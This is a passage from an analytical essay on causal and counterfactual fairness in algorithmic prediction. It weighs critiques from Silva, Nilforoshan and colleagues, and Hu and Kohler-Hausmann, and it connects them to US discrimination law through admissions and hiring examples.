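Silva identifies this as the error in the proof, which treats a mathematical construct as a real cause. His counterexample standardises each person's score within their group. This equalises the distributions, but twins get equal predictions only if a person's two potential scores are perfectly correlated, which data can't confirm. Rosenblatt and Witter do say their result is for someone who may choose the causal model. It therefore shows that some causal model would make the predictor fair, which doesn't help an applicant if that model is false.

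Their experiments compare six methods on the law-school data. Two of them adjust the Full model's predictions and need no causal model. One rescales the predictions so that every group has the same average and spread. The other finds each student's percentile within their group and gives them the prediction at that percentile in the whole population. The last column gives the p-value of a test for differences between groups defined by race and sex. A small value is strong evidence of a difference, while a large one means only that the test found none.

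| Method | RMSE | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Residuals | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Rescaling within groups | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Matching ranks | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Both simple methods had a lower error than the predictor based on estimated knowledge, which was the only causal method to pass the test. Predicting from residuals had an even lower error but failed the test. This failure is stronger evidence against the assumed equations than against the definition, because Kusner and colleagues had pointed out that a model with exact additive equations implies demographic parity, so data can refute such a model.

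The second row is also misleading. Rosenblatt and Witter present it as the first level of Kusner and colleagues' approach, but that level excludes descendants of A, and this model uses only descendants of A. Its error is suspicious too, since Kusner and colleagues got an error of 0.894 from the same two features.

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared how each method ranked 40 Black men. The simple methods kept the Full model's order, and the causal ones changed it. They propose keeping the order within each group as a goal in its own right, because people would find such predictions easier to trust. Silva replies that first-year grades are so hard to predict that there is little reason to preserve the Full model's order. He compared a regression's ranking of 40 Black students with their ranking by actual grades and found that the two agreed poorly.

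I think the experiments show that a method without a causal model can reach demographic parity with less loss of accuracy. They don't test whether twins get equal predictions. In the hiring example, rescaling turns the score X into roughly 1 + 1.41 × (X − 2A), with a mean squared error of 2.17. Twins get the same rescaled score under the original equation but not under the rival one, in which X = 2 − U for applicants with A = 1.

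The objection does succeed against interventional fairness in its simplest form, which is the same as demographic parity when nothing causes A.

### Does everyone end up worse off?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, judge fairness definitions by the decisions they lead to. They imagine a college that wants its students to graduate and also values diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if the college could adopt another that everyone with a say prefers, however much weight each puts on diversity.

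They prove that policies satisfying path-specific fairness, of which counterfactual fairness is a special case, are almost always dominated in this sense. The main conditions are:

- The decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. They can disagree about the value of diversity.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, with no cluster of people at exactly the same value. This must also hold jointly for the values that a person would have in each group.
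- Fairness has to hold separately for at least two kinds of applicant, and each kind includes members of every group.

"Almost always" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but they are as rare as a dart hitting the exact centre of a board.

An undominated policy has one cut-off for each group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, setting one cut-off determines the other, so only one can be chosen freely. If fairness must hold for several kinds of applicant, that one choice has to satisfy several equations at once, which would happen only by coincidence.

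#### The admissions simulation

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a college with 100,000 applicants for 50,000 places. A third of the applicants belonged to a target group whose educational opportunities were one standard deviation lower on average. Opportunities affected academic preparation, and both affected test scores. The college saw only each applicant's race and test score, and it counted each target-group student it admitted as worth an extra quarter of a graduate.

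The best policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery that gave everyone a 50 per cent chance of admission. Path-specific fairness led to the same lottery, even though it ruled out only the effect of race that reached the score through opportunities without passing through preparation. Three other causal definitions, which concern how admission affects students, also led to dominated policies.

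Under the simulation's equations, the lottery admits about 16,700 target-group students, and about 62 per cent of all admitted students would graduate. Admitting the top half of each group by test score would admit just as many target-group students, and about three-quarters of all admitted students would graduate. The college could then lower the target group's cut-off slightly and do better than the lottery on both of its aims, with more target-group students and more graduates.

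The proof that only a lottery will do is short:

1. Take the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Under counterfactual fairness, this chance equals the average chance they would have had with the other race.
2. Nobody has a higher chance than the maximum, so the average can equal it only if all their possible counterparts have that chance too.
3. In the simulation, a person with any given score could have had any other score with the other race. Everyone of the other race therefore has the maximum chance.
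4. Everyone of the first race has counterparts of the other race, so by the same averaging they have the maximum chance as well.

The result is stranger if the college also knows applicants' ages, which race doesn't affect. A fair policy could then use age but still not test scores.

#### How far the result reaches

The hiring example is an exception because each applicant's score exactly determines their twin's score. The employer can hire everyone with skill above 0 by setting the score cut-off at 0 for applicants with A = 0 and at 2 for the rest. This policy treats twins alike, and an employer would choose it anyway if it valued each hire from the group with A = 0 as much as two extra points of performance.

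Nilforoshan and colleagues doubt that this exception is common, since race probably affects different people's scores by different amounts. That seems right. If the correlation between an applicant's two potential scores were 0.9 instead of 1, the employer could achieve exact fairness only by using a lottery.

But this is a reason to stop requiring exact fairness. If skill is normally distributed, the same two cut-offs would give 14 per cent of applicants a different decision from their twin's at a correlation of 0.9. A single cut-off of 1 for everyone would give 68 per cent a different decision. The theorem doesn't cover policies that are only approximately fair or quantify how much a dominated policy loses.

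Silva replies to such criticism by separating predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness limits the information in a prediction, and a college can combine that prediction with other aims when it makes offers. This helps only if a fair prediction contains some information. In the simulation it can't contain any, because the proof above also applies to predictions made from race and test score.

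A defender of the standard could instead reject graduate numbers and diversity as the measures for judging it. Because the theorem relies on those measures, it gives no reason to abandon the standard to someone who thinks that treating twins alike matters in itself. It does undercut the argument that the standard benefits the disadvantaged group.

Silva finds a related worry about those benefits better motivated than the technical objections. If a business owner faces prejudice from local customers, a fair prediction may help her get a loan, but the prejudice remains and she may end up in debt. He suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and a fair one to rank the rest, with public funds or tax incentives to share the cost of failures. These measures would address the harm to borrowers, though they would need funding.

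*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) revisits the same admissions model and proposes a measure of how decisions affect people's lives. A range of undominated policies score perfectly on this measure, so causal reasoning about fairness doesn't have to lead to dominated policies.

The objection also applies to causal distance, because a rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with that distance is counterfactually fair. It doesn't apply to interventional fairness without admissible attributes, which compares only the population as a whole. In the simulation, admitting the top half of each group satisfies that definition, and no other policy dominates it.

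### Can race or sex change while the person stays the same?

Anthis and Veitch describe Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant whom a court has assessed as high-risk. They ask whether a White Bob would have White parents, or White grandparents as well, and whether he would have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood. They don't try to settle these questions, but the answers change the calculation. Suppose one of the two points that A adds in the hiring example comes through neighbourhood. The twin of the applicant with a score of 3 then scores 1 if the neighbourhood changes with A, and 2 if it doesn't.

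The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong even as a theory. This differs from the usual objection to treating race as a cause, which is that nobody can manipulate it. Kohler-Hausmann reasons that calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it. We therefore need an account of the social practices that make up a racial category, and a moral theory of fair treatment given what the category is, and measuring the effect of switching race provides neither.

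In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) direct this argument at causal graphs. A causal graph assumes modularity, meaning that one can change one mechanism without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption fails for sex because many of its supposed effects are constitutive: they are part of what sex is as a social category, as a hydrogen atom is part of a water molecule and not a cause of it.

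Their main analogy is Catholicism. A graph might show "Catholic" as a cause of attending Sunday Mass. If one then intervened so that all Catholics attended a Saturday synagogue service instead, the graph would imply that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had the same other effects. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if the whole religion abandoned it, the category would change.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about Berkeley, which admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones, though the gap vanished within departments. The standard causal analysis separates a direct effect of sex from an effect through choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. If men and women chose mathematics equally often, sex would mean something else, and we might not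 be able to judge from its direct effect in that world whether admissions are discriminatory in ours.

They also ask why a direct effect of sex would be wrong. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would become the kind of discrimination that worries us only if society also steered these people away from certain careers. On this view, the direct effect is objectionable because of the indirect effects that a causal analysis sets aside.

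This is a good argument against treating the line between direct and indirect effects as a moral boundary, but a less convincing reason to stop asking causal questions. An employer can ask how much of a gap in test scores comes from unequal training without claiming that sex would mean the same thing if training were equal. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recommend diagrams of what constitutes a category, but they offer no procedure for turning such a diagram into a prediction, and they accept that deciding which predictions are fair would still require a moral theory.

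#### Intervening on something narrower

One reply is to intervene on perceived race. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that researchers can do this by changing the name on a job application or hiding a person's appearance. But changing how others perceive an applicant's race can't change the applicant's past, so this reply works only for the direct effect. It can't justify subtracting two points from the applicant's score, which counterfactual fairness requires in the hiring example.

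Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) ask what a decision-maker perceives when perceiving race. A name that suggests a person's race may also suggest a neighbourhood or a social class. An experiment with names can't determine which of those impressions belong to race, so someone has to decide.

Another reply is to intervene on particular components of the sensitive attribute. Silva grants that race has many aspects and that no obvious intervention controls them all, but he argues that this does not rule out individual aspects as causes. If the two points in the hiring example come from better training, the employer can ask what each applicant would have scored with the same training, a clear question that an experiment could help to answer. But the fair prediction would then correct for training, including for people in the advantaged group who missed out on it.

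The objection to switching race or sex applies to every definition that does so within a causal model, whether for one person or for a population. Choosing fair and unfair paths doesn't avoid it, because path-specific methods still switch race at the top of the graph and follow the consequences, as noted in an essay in the online publication Phenomenal World (2019). Interventional fairness partly avoids the objection, because an employer can satisfy this definition without imagining that anyone's sex has changed where it coincides with demographic parity. Kilbertus and colleagues' answer was to intervene on a proxy, such as a name, instead.

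### The but-for test

Defenders of causal definitions often appeal to US discrimination law. Under the but-for test, a plaintiff must show that the decision would have been different but for a protected characteristic. Anthis and Veitch cite the Supreme Court's use of this test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). They also cite *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the Court held that a racial disparity in outcomes was not sufficient evidence of discrimination.

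Pearl supports his causal account with a ruling in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the question was whether the employer would have treated a worker of another race the same way if all else had been equal. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) criticises Pearl's use of this question for reducing race to skin type.

The legal test also differs from counterfactual fairness because it changes A while holding everything else fixed. The predictor X passes the legal test and the counterfactually fair predictor, X − 2A + 1, fails it, just as they do when a tester flips only the recorded value of A.

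Using A in the prediction could be a legal problem for the employer. Plečko and Bareinboim describe disparate treatment, the doctrine against treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as prohibiting the use of that characteristic in the decision. They link it to the direct effect of A. Silva would answer that X − 2A + 1 uses A only to recover skill, and that a prediction isn't discriminatory just because it can be expressed in terms of A. This is a reasonable ethical reply, but a rejected applicant could still point out that someone with the same score and a different sex got the job.

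Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that the law also goes beyond the but-for test, since Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers cases where sex or race was a "motivating factor" alongside others. Suppose an employer rejects a woman both for her sex and for a low score that would have ruled her out anyway. Her sex was a motivating factor, but the employer would also have rejected a man with the same score, so comparing their outcomes shows no effect of sex.

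Disparate impact, the doctrine that covers neutral-looking practices with unequal results, involves a different causal question. Plečko and Bareinboim quote the Supreme Court to show that the plaintiff has to identify a policy that caused the disparity. A court can examine how the gap between men and women would change if an employer dropped a hiring test, without having to say what any applicant would have been like with a different sex. The employer can then argue that the test is necessary for the job, which makes the doctrine closer to path-specific fairness than to a ban on every effect of A.
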